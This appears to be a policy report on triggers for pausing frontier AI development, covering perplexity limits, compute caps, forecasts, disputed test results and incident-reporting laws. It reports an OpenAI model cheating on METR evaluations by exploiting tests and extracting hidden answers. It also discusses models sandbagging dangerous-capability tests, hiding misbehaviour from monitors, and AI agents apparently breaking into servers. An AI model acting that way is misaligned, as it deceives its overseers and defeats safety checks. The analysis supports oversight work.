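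| Further transformative abilities, of an unknown kind | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the proposal also doesn't specify how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it.

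Held-out loss could give good warning, because a developer can measure it at any point in pretraining and estimate its final value before pretraining starts. Barnett and Besiroglu, quoted in *What I Read* (afairless, 2023), say that scaling laws (formulas fitted to earlier runs) help to predict loss from inputs such as compute and data. They add that somebody still has to work out what a given loss means for performance. Most of the objections to Pachocki's proposal are about this step.

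Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. He also says it wasn't obvious in advance that the abilities would appear at the levels where they did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, went further and said nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which levels. The window of 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore an extrapolation from a handful of models and, unlike the capability thresholds for weapons, is not based on a threat model.

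A model can gain a dangerous skill while its average loss barely changes. Du (2024) writes the probability of a correct answer as p = e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that answer, and notes that average loss does not straightforwardly determine task performance. Suppose one token in 10,000 concerns some dangerous skill, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1. Its chance of predicting each one correctly rises from under 1% to 37%, but average loss over the whole text falls by only 0.0004, too small a change to detect with a limit set in hundredths. In practice many skills improve together, and across public models average benchmark scores have risen almost in step with how well the models predict outside text. But a trigger for catastrophic harm depends on particular skills, which may not follow the average.

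Zvi Mowshowitz supports tracking perplexity but objects that it covers only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture". Pachocki lists the same weakness, noting that step-by-step reasoning drastically increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in between came from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 could have not been reached in that whole period, and so have missed any ability that mattered at the time, even as METR's time horizon kept doubling.

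Comparing losses between companies is harder still, because developers use different test texts and different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens, and model A's loss averages 0.80 per token, for a total of 200. Another tokenizer cuts the same text into 200 tokens, and model B's loss averages 0.95 per token, for a total of 190. Model B predicts the text better because its total loss is lower, even though its average loss per token is higher. Lambert warns in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that a developer can lower perplexity simply by changing the size of the vocabulary.

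Microsoft has shown that companies can get round this if they cooperate. OpenAI let it use the same test set, and Microsoft's model already used the same tokenizer, so its score of 0.819 is directly comparable with OpenAI's. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested that other companies might report bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the raw text and so removes most of the tokenizer problem. Companies would still need a shared test set that no developer had trained on, and OpenAI's private code can't fill that role for the whole industry.

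The last weakness on Pachocki's list is that nobody knows how low loss can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss left. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 37.5% of the avoidable loss if that floor is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor. If he is right, limits spaced evenly along the scale would give developers less and less warning.

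Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who also writes on AI and compute, is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. The curve is nearly flat for years and then drops steeply from GPT-5.3 onward. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right but accepts that it is possible, because OpenAI admits that it had little held-out data. This matters for a trigger because a developer would use the recent slope to estimate when the curve will reach 0.70, and that estimate would be unreliable if the slope is an artefact.

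Staff at METR were more favourable to perplexity. Ajeya Cotra called it a natural metric to track and limit in many schemes for slowing AI. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, wasn't sure it was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains account for much of the speed-up in AI research. A compute limit would not stop a model that reaches the same ability with a third of the compute, but a perplexity limit would if the efficiency gain came in pretraining.

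Mowshowitz thinks that how the score changes within one family of models matters most at first, and that comparisons between companies can wait. A company could already base a trigger on such changes. For instance, it might commit to running every dangerous-capability test on a base model whose loss is 0.03 below its predecessor's, before reinforcement learning starts. It would need a separate rule for gains from reinforcement learning. Such a trigger would pause work during the tests, and a longer pause would depend on the results.

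### Compute caps or capability levels in law

Eight days after Pachocki's post, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a different basis for limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but outlines a US law that would let the government hold back particular models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes two versions of the law. One would limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, and the other would forbid the training and deployment of models above a certain capability without appropriate safeguards. Amodei prefers the capability rule, with a regulatory agency setting the thresholds. According to Hot Air's summary, the agency could block a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent risk.

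His preference makes sense because compute thresholds become outdated. An agency can revise a capability threshold without waiting for a new law, and the threshold still applies if a developer finds a way to reach the same ability with less compute. Lifland and colleagues define pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed, which makes limiting compute only a means of pacing.

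But a rule against *training* a model that is too capable is hard to apply, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The agency would have to predict the model's capability from the planned compute, the expected loss or tests on the previous model, or else test unfinished versions during the run. The predictions would have the same weaknesses as the earlier signals. A capability rule for deployment avoids those weaknesses because the agency can test the finished model. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has stated a preference for capability tests without naming a concrete metric, and his objection is strongest for training, where an agency would most need a metric.

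*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the kind of compute limit that Amodei decided against. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on research to make models more capable and 19% on serving customers. The government would then cap the research share. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, meaning a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to prepare something more durable.

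Because the cap is a share of each company's compute, it doesn't become outdated as training runs grow. It always applies, whatever the models can do, so it needs no observation to take effect, but it slows safe research along with dangerous research. An agency that distrusted its own ability to measure capability might still prefer it. The proposals could be combined fairly easily, with the agency using audited compute figures to decide which planned runs to examine first.

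### Research automation

The share of AI research that AI systems do affects how fast all the other indicators will move. If automated research cut the doubling time of dangerous ability from four months to two, ability would grow about 23-fold instead of 4.8-fold during the nine-month delay in the earlier example. An alert threshold that left enough room at the slower rate would then be far too high.

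*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) defines two thresholds, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. At Threshold One, AI agents automate most of a company's internal research and engineering. A company has reached it when losing the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. Companies are unlikely to test this directly, so Clymer and colleagues suggest tracking how much code the agents write on their own, whether they can do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how helpful the technical staff find them.

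Threshold Two concerns what the agents could bring about. A developer crosses it if agents can improve themselves or other AI systems to catastrophic capabilities under all of these conditions:

- they get there quickly, for example within a year;
- they use less than 100 times the compute that leading developers spend on training;
- they need no more human help than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

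"Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or to kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues say developers may never cross this threshold, since fast improvement through software alone may be impossible. The threshold is also hard to observe, because a direct test would mean letting the agents try.

The paper presents the thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". They are not binding, and they mark the points by which certain protections should be ready. Before Threshold One, a developer should understand the safety-critical details of how its systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that misuse its computers. Before Threshold Two, it should be quick to tell its government about new catastrophic risks and have security strong enough to stop both outsiders and its own AI systems from taking the software.

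Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If a company began preparing only when it reached Threshold One, and ability doubled every four months, ability would grow 64-fold before the protections were in place.

Anthropic has published the most detailed company figures. It reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September it added an index of research automation, in which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that it used its own models to make the ratings.

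Two readings are weak evidence of how much time is left. If February's figure was 1%, a straight line through both points gives 51% for February 2027. An S-shaped curve, which is common when a new technology replaces an old one, gives about 92%. A company that set a trigger at 75% would have several more months to prepare if the figure followed the straight line than if it followed the curve. The company also decides what counts as leading a piece of work, so it could change its reading by changing the definition.

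Critics doubt that such figures are good evidence of self-improvement. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that AI writing more of the code suggests the technology is helpful, and that he saw no cause for concern. His doubt is reasonable for the code figure. If writing code was never the main constraint on research, automating most of it may speed up the research very little, because someone still has to choose the experiments and wait for the results.

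The more direct measure is whether models improve faster than they used to, which OpenAI and Anthropic both include in their thresholds for self-improvement. But the cause of a speed-up is hard to establish. OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026 than before, and Free Press Journal reports that the company credits this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation. The cause may not matter much for a trigger meant to preserve response time, because safeguards are needed sooner whether people or AI agents sped up the work. It matters more for predicting future progress, since agents that improve their successors could keep increasing the speed, while growth in spending and chip supply runs into limits.

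### Forecasts

A forecast can give the longest warning, because it requires only people willing to put a probability on an event, even before there is a model, a training run or an agreed metric. For example, a panel might estimate each month the probability that a model will exceed the alert threshold for cyberattacks by 1 March if training continues as planned. If the median estimate is above 30% two months in a row, the company would stop the run until it had finished the matching safeguards.

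The question is about a test result because people can check it within months and learn how accurate the panel is. A question about catastrophe would be closer to what matters, but nobody could build up a record on it. Even with a test result, a high forecast could not be checked if it led to a pause, because training would not continue as planned. The panel's record would then come mostly from the occasions when it saw little danger.

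Who issues the forecast matters a great deal. Company staff can see the loss curves and early test results, but many of them own shares that could lose value in a pause. An outside panel is more independent but knows less. A prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, updates within hours, but someone with enough money and a stake in whether a pause happens could push the price across the trigger threshold. The most workable arrangement seems to be a panel appointed by a regulator and given confidential access to company data, though companies would have to trust the panel with their secrets.

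The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that surveys experts and superforecasters (people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests), has compared such predictions with what happened. In its 2022 tournament, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI systems would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. A rule that fired at 5% would have fired on the experts' forecast but not on the superforecasters'. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

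A panel with this bias will tend to cause misses, which a company can reduce by lowering its threshold to match the panel's record. If events that the panel rated 10% likely had happened 30% of the time, a company that wanted to stop at a true risk of 30% should stop when the panel says 10%. This correction needs many scored questions, and it overcorrects if the forecasters have already learned from their mistakes and raised their estimates.

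Forecasters have underestimated how quickly models reach certain scores, but this doesn't show that they also underestimate harm. The same people might overestimate how many criminals would use those models. A company that corrects for the known bias would do better to ask forecasters about capabilities and estimate the harm separately.

Better information might help more than any correction. The experts and superforecasters in 2022 had no access to the loss figures that OpenAI published four years later. Pachocki, who had access to them, now warns that AI could help bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". He gave no probability, so a trigger of this kind couldn't use his warning as it stands.

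## Why leading indicators are disputed

A trigger based on a leading indicator has to stop work before anything has gone wrong. The main objection to such triggers is that people who can dispute a warning will not obey it. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A leading indicator crosses its threshold before the harm, so the evidence always leaves open the possibility that continuing is safe.
2. Anyone who wants to continue can therefore give a plausible explanation of why this particular reading is harmless.
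3. The people who decide on the pause either want to continue themselves or get their information from people who do.
4. A pause costs them a great deal at once, while the harm is uncertain and would fall mostly on others.
5. They will therefore accept the harmless explanation and carry on.

A leading indicator by definition leaves room for doubt, but whether that doubt leads to a dispute depends on the rule. A rule can require a result that a company would struggle to explain away, such as fifty amateurs each completing a harmless stand-in for a biological weapon with a model's guidance while observers watched. It can also give the decision to someone who loses nothing in a pause, or require a response much less burdensome than a pause, so that people comply despite their doubts. Disputes are most likely when the threshold is vague, the required response is burdensome, and the developer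 judges for itself whether the threshold has been met. Several thresholds now in use fit this description.

People can dispute the measurement, what it implies about harm, or the motives of whoever interprets it. These disputes need different remedies. For example, a more accurate test won't settle an argument about whether the score matters.

### Uncertain measurements

Even a routine capability measurement has a wide margin of error. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. If horizons double every four months, that range covers about nine months of progress. A company with a four-hour threshold could honestly have argued either that the model was probably below it or that it might well have crossed it.

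GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, was much harder to measure. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored these attempts. The last column below applies the 40-hour threshold from the earlier example.

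| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | 40-hour threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None reported | Yes |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the middle estimate's interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

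METR's standard method is sensible for measuring how much useful work a model can do. But a model that cheats more gets a lower score, so a pause trigger based on that score is less likely to stop a less trustworthy model. The right scoring also depends on the danger in question. Extracting hidden source code is cheating on a programming task, but it's close to what a test for hacking ability should detect. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task influence how often a model cheats, so two careful testers could get different results even if they agreed on scoring.

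A low score can also mean that the testers failed to get the best out of the model, which takes good prompts, suitable tools and sometimes extra training. This work is known as elicitation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods from the research organisation RAND, reports that developers often publish benchmark scores obtained with non-standard prompts, and that outside testers often get substantially lower scores. Developers want high scores on those benchmarks, but they would prefer a low score on a test that could trigger a pause. They could get one without falsifying anything by putting little effort into elicitation.

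The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. METR observed that Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test for dangerous capabilities could deliberately do badly on it, and the result would look the same as a lack of ability. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. It might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A clean result from a later model could therefore mean either that the developer had fixed the problem or that the model had got better at hiding it.

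Even an accurate test would be open to dispute, because capability has no agreed unit. Nobody knows whether ten extra points on a test are the same gain in ability at the bottom of the scale as at the top, whereas one degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere. Time horizons seem more natural because they are measured in units of time. METR's figures were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If every extra minute were the same gain in ability, that one upgrade would have added more than all earlier AI progress combined. Counted in doublings, it added about 1.3, which sounds more believable, but the data don't show that doublings are the right unit either.

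A basic trigger can work without a real unit of ability, because people need only agree that higher scores mean more ability to say that a model has crossed a threshold on a given test. But the earlier calculation of where to set an alert needs such a unit, because it treats a doubled horizon as doubled dangerous ability. Limits based on perplexity have the same weakness.

### The gap between a score and a harm

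People who accept a model's test score can still disagree about what it means in the real world. The clearest example is biology, where frontier models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge, designing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting them. The models might therefore be able to help an amateur make a weapon, but the amateur would still have to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and do the work by hand.

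*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work, in what it describes as the largest public randomised trial of its kind. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and many were short or had ten participants or fewer. The researchers randomly assigned novices to use either AI models or ordinary internet resources while attempting a series of laboratory tasks. The tasks came from an area of biology with both medical and harmful uses. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

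The trial appears to be strong evidence against treating benchmark scores as a measure of danger, because the models did well on written tests, yet the people who used them were no more likely to finish the work. But with success rates this low, the trial could easily have missed a small or moderate effect. If each group had 75 people, for example, about four succeeded with AI and five without, and a trial of that size would miss a true doubling of the success rate about three times out of four. A determined group might also learn to use the models better than the novices in the trial did. And the models dated from mid-2025, so developers had released stronger ones by the time the results came out in February 2026. A company that wants to continue development can cite the trial, and its critics can reply that the trial didn't test the current model.

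Anthropic met the same difficulty with its own models and called it a "zone of ambiguity" when it announced its new Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). Its models pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

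Some invented numbers show why a pass on a quick test settles so little. Suppose that one in ten models at this level could really guide an amateur to a weapon. Of those models, 99% pass a written test, but so do 60% of the harmless ones. If a model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 10% to about 0.3%. If it passes, the chance rises only to

(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 15%.

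Two people can agree that a test shows a 15% chance of a model helping an amateur build a biological weapon, yet one can call that an obvious reason to stop while the other says the model is probably harmless. More testing of this kind can't resolve their disagreement, because it is about how much risk is acceptable.

In cybersecurity, how much harm a capability causes also depends on the defenders. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers break in, but it also helps the software's owners fix the flaws first. Sarma and colleagues note that whether a new ability changes the balance between attackers and defenders depends on practical barriers as well as technical potential. A company could accept that its model had broken into twenty test systems and still argue, perhaps correctly, that releasing it to defenders would make real systems safer. That argument may justify giving defenders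 access, but it does little to justify further training of a model that its developer can't control.

### The interest of whoever reads the result

Ambiguity in a test result does more damage when whoever interprets it benefits from a particular reading. Sarma and colleagues describe two episodes in which companies had more influence over a benchmark than outsiders realised. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a Llama 4 model to a public leaderboard but released a substantially different version. Both companies wanted to look capable, whereas a company whose test result could trigger a pause wants to look less capable and has at least as much at stake.

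When Anthropic adopted its first policy in 2023, it hoped that capability thresholds would make it build safeguards in time and would produce evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. By its own account, the thresholds had some success inside the company but didn't create the wider agreement about risk that it had hoped for. They proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, it took precautions, but such uncertain results were weak grounds for persuading others to do the same.

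The pause pledge also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since that would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. GovAI reports this as one of Anthropic's justifications for the rewrite. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has acknowledged enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements.

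This is good evidence that people who stand to lose from a pause are drawn towards the harmless explanation, but it doesn't show that they gave in to it. Anthropic also had reasons other than ambiguity for weakening the pledge. It said that the political climate was hostile to regulation and that no company could realistically put some of the safeguards in place alone. For example, it quoted an earlier RAND report on protecting model weights, which described the highest level of security as "currently not possible". Even a perfectly clear test result would not have made that security possible, and a company has a reason to drop a rule it cannot meet, however good the measurement is.

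Critics focused on the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the rewrite as a matter of trust because Anthropic abandoned commitments that included not moving ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Others replied that a company hasn't really committed to pausing if it can change the rule whenever it likes. GovAI was at first rather negative, mainly because of the dropped pledge, but became more positive after studying the changes. It had already thought an actual pause unlikely, and an escape clause in the old policy would have let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. GovAI preferred an honest statement of the constraints to a promise the company would not keep.

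GovAI also points out that Anthropic gave up a credible way to signal that it considered the risks serious, because an actual pause would have been expensive. The regular risk reports that Anthropic now promises are much cheaper to produce, and GovAI writes that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" except under the narrow conditions in which an independent third party has to review them.

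Critics object that a company can change its own rule, and this is hard to answer for any voluntary trigger. A dispute about a test result may delay a pause, but rewriting the policy can remove it altogether. The company might have a good reason, such as learning that the old threshold was badly chosen, but outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from dropping a rule because it was about to require a pause.

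### Whether past milestones show that trip wires fail

Sarma and colleagues use the history of AI milestones to argue against automatic triggers, which they call "trip wires". AI systems have passed professional examinations, reached the top of benchmarks designed to last for years and gained users very quickly, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They think this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute a milestone's significance when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody could have foreseen. They would instead use indicators to structure continuing assessment and give people a shared vocabulary.

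Governments' inaction after past AI milestones is weaker evidence against automatic triggers than it looks. No government had committed to pausing development if a model passed a bar exam, for example, so the lack of a response doesn't show that governments ignore rules they have adopted. Inaction may also have been correct, since most of these milestones did little direct harm. A fairer test would look only at the few thresholds that had a required response attached. The review's observation does show that a striking result won't produce a policy by itself, which is a reason to write down the response in advance.

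Sarma and colleagues do recommend explicit triggers, but for *reassessment*. These are tied to observable events, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own or automating more than half of AI research. Crossing such a line would require decision-makers to revise their assumptions, without committing them to a particular response. This is easier to comply with than a pause, because decision-makers can reassess without admitting that a model is dangerous. But if the reassessment has no deadline and development continues by default, disputing the evidence is enough to prevent a pause. The review by Sarma and colleagues discloses that language models did the primary drafting, under the direction of human researchers who checked and revised the text.

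### How much of the dispute a better rule can remove

One reply to the disputability argument is to change what the evidence has to show. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, a model could keep the lighter safeguards only if tests showed it to be "sufficiently far below" the capability threshold. The company had to act once it could no longer rule out the danger, even if it hadn't proved that the model was dangerous. For this reason, in May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter of the two sets it had defined in detail, which include filters against help with chemical and biological weapons and stronger protection of the weights.

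Anthropic applied the rule even though the evidence was ambiguous and it was judging its own model, which is a clear counterexample to the claim that nobody obeys a disputable trigger. But the rule required safeguards rather than a halt, and Anthropic later said it had been able to introduce them at a reasonable cost. Nine months later, the company still had no decisive evidence that the biological risk was high or low. A pause that could end only when the question was settled would have lasted that whole time, and Anthropic would have been much less likely to keep to it.

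Reversing the burden of proof turns doubt into a reason to act, so it deals well with both measurement error and the uncertain link to harm. But it also makes the trigger fire much more often. In the written-test example, if a company had to act whenever the chance of danger was above 1%, every model that passed the test would set off the trigger. Those models make up 64% of the total, and about 85% of them would be harmless. As models improve and almost all of them pass, the trigger would fire for almost every model, like a gate. Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does.

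People can also dispute what counts as ruling a danger out. METR had no robust measurement of Sol, yet it concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This evidence can reasonably support a judgement about what is most likely, but under a strict "cannot rule out" standard, someone could object that the trend is weak evidence about an unusual model and that the scores came from the company with the most to lose. The standard therefore needs a number or a list of acceptable evidence, or people will still dispute what "rule out" means.

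The standard also doesn't persuade people who haven't accepted it. Anthropic could apply it to its own models, but saying "we can't show that this is safe" did little to persuade competitors or governments. They would have to agree to the standard before a particular model was in question, ideally while none of them knew whose model would reach the threshold first.

Outside judges are the obvious answer to a conflict of interest, but METR's evaluation of Sol shows that current arrangements give them only limited independence. METR published results that didn't flatter OpenAI, including the high rate of cheating. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR's informal understanding was that these teams would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review.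 Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A judge in that position reduces suspicion without removing it. To reduce it further, the judge would need the right to publish its verdict, access that the company cannot withdraw after a bad result, and funding that doesn't depend on being invited back. Even a fully independent judge would have faced the same three readings of Sol. Its independence would give people more reason to believe that it chose among them honestly, without making any of them more accurate.

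Agreeing on the scoring method beforehand does help with the choice between methods. The novice biology trial is a useful model. Its researchers registered the study in advance, fixed their statistical plan before they could see who had received which treatment, and had independent adjudicators, so they could not pick the analysis they preferred after seeing the results. If a pause trigger had specified METR's standard scoring, Sol's official reading would have been 11.3 hours, and nobody could have substituted 71 or 270 afterwards.

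But that number would have been precise and possibly very wrong. METR already had a standard method and still didn't trust the result, because the model's cheating had made the method unreliable. A good rule therefore also has to cover cases where the test breaks down. If reasonable scoring methods fall on different sides of the threshold, the rule could require the developer to treat the model as having crossed it until a better test settles the matter. With a 40-hour threshold, Sol would then have been held. The developer would also have a reason to fix the cheating, though it would have to check that it hadn't just trained the model to cheat less visibly.

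A lower alert threshold can make the disagreement irrelevant. In the earlier example with a four-month doubling time, the alert for a 40-hour threshold was set at 8.4 hours. All three of METR's estimates for Sol are above that, so the alert would have gone off whichever scoring the rule used. The interval around the lowest estimate goes down to five hours, so a company that wanted to ignore the alert could still have argued about the margin of error, but it could no longer have relied on how METR treats cheating.

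These measures do much less to establish how a score relates to harm. An independent judge can apply an agreed method to a well-run test and still not know how likely a model at that level is to help someone kill thousands of people. Larger laboratory trials could narrow the range of estimates if developers were willing to hold a model back until the results were in. Without such trials, the evidence that is hardest to dispute comes from past incidents.

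## Incidents and misuse as triggers

An incident trigger halts development because something has already gone wrong. It is appealing because it depends on whether an event happened, such as an AI system breaking into a hospital's computers, and doesn't require anyone to make a prediction. But there are several steps between the event and the halt, and people can disagree or lose time at most of them.

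### From an event to a halt

A company could adopt a rule that applies when one of its AI agents gets into a computer system without the owner's permission and reads or changes non-public files. Within 24 hours, the company would stop every run in which that model has internet access, and within three days it would tell the system's owner. It would restart the runs once an outside security firm had confirmed that new controls work.

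The rule defines an event (unauthorised access) and a severity level (non-public files), so it isn't triggered every time an agent requests a page it isn't allowed to see. It also names the activity that must stop, so staff don't have to work this out during an emergency. Somebody still has to detect the event, establish which model was responsible (attribution), and report it to people who can act on it.

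If the company takes 20 days to notice a break-in, five to trace it to its own model and one to shut down the runs, the response time is 26 days. The rule can prevent only harms that occur more than 26 days after the first. Lowering the severity level, for instance to attempted break-ins, would make the rule fire earlier and more often, much as an alert threshold does for test scores.

Attribution is hard because the victim and the developer each hold only part of the evidence. The victim may see an intrusion without knowing whose model caused it. The developer has a record of what its model did but may not have noticed the intrusion among billions of runs. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack on its servers four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the developer has published the model's weights, it has no record of how people use the model,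 and attribution may fail altogether.

### What the law counts as an incident

Legislators have already defined incidents, though for the purpose of reporting them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Act's definition, which *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* quotes in full, covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

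- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on reporting serious incidents covers high-risk systems, a separate category that leaves out general-purpose models. Developers of general-purpose models can instead follow a voluntary Code of Practice. Its reporting deadlines appear in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has reproduced online. The time limit depends on the kind of harm and starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm. The code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity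 breaches, which don't appear by name in the Act's list. These breaches include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, whether by people or by the model itself.

California's SB 53 uses a narrower term, the critical safety incident. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
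- harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Only the fourth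 kind of critical safety incident can occur before anyone is harmed.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines critical safety incidents in almost the same words (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026) but sets a shorter reporting deadline. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026).

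| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Does an incident by itself require a pause? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No, but it can reopen the decision to proceed |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
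| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, the reporting rules include no pause |

The European code comes closest to a pause trigger. Companies that sign it agree to develop, sell or use a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. If a serious incident undermines that judgement, the company must reassess the model and, if the risks are no longer acceptable, reduce them before proceeding. This may mean restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. But the company makes the judgement itself, need only finish the reassessment within "a reasonable amount of time", and doesn't have to stop work in the meantime. The AI Act separately lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can choose whether to use this power,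 which concerns the market and so would do little about a danger that arises during training.

SB 53 could enforce a pause indirectly, through its fines for companies that violate their own frameworks. A company whose framework promised a pause after an incident would have to pause or pay a fine, but nothing requires companies to make that promise.

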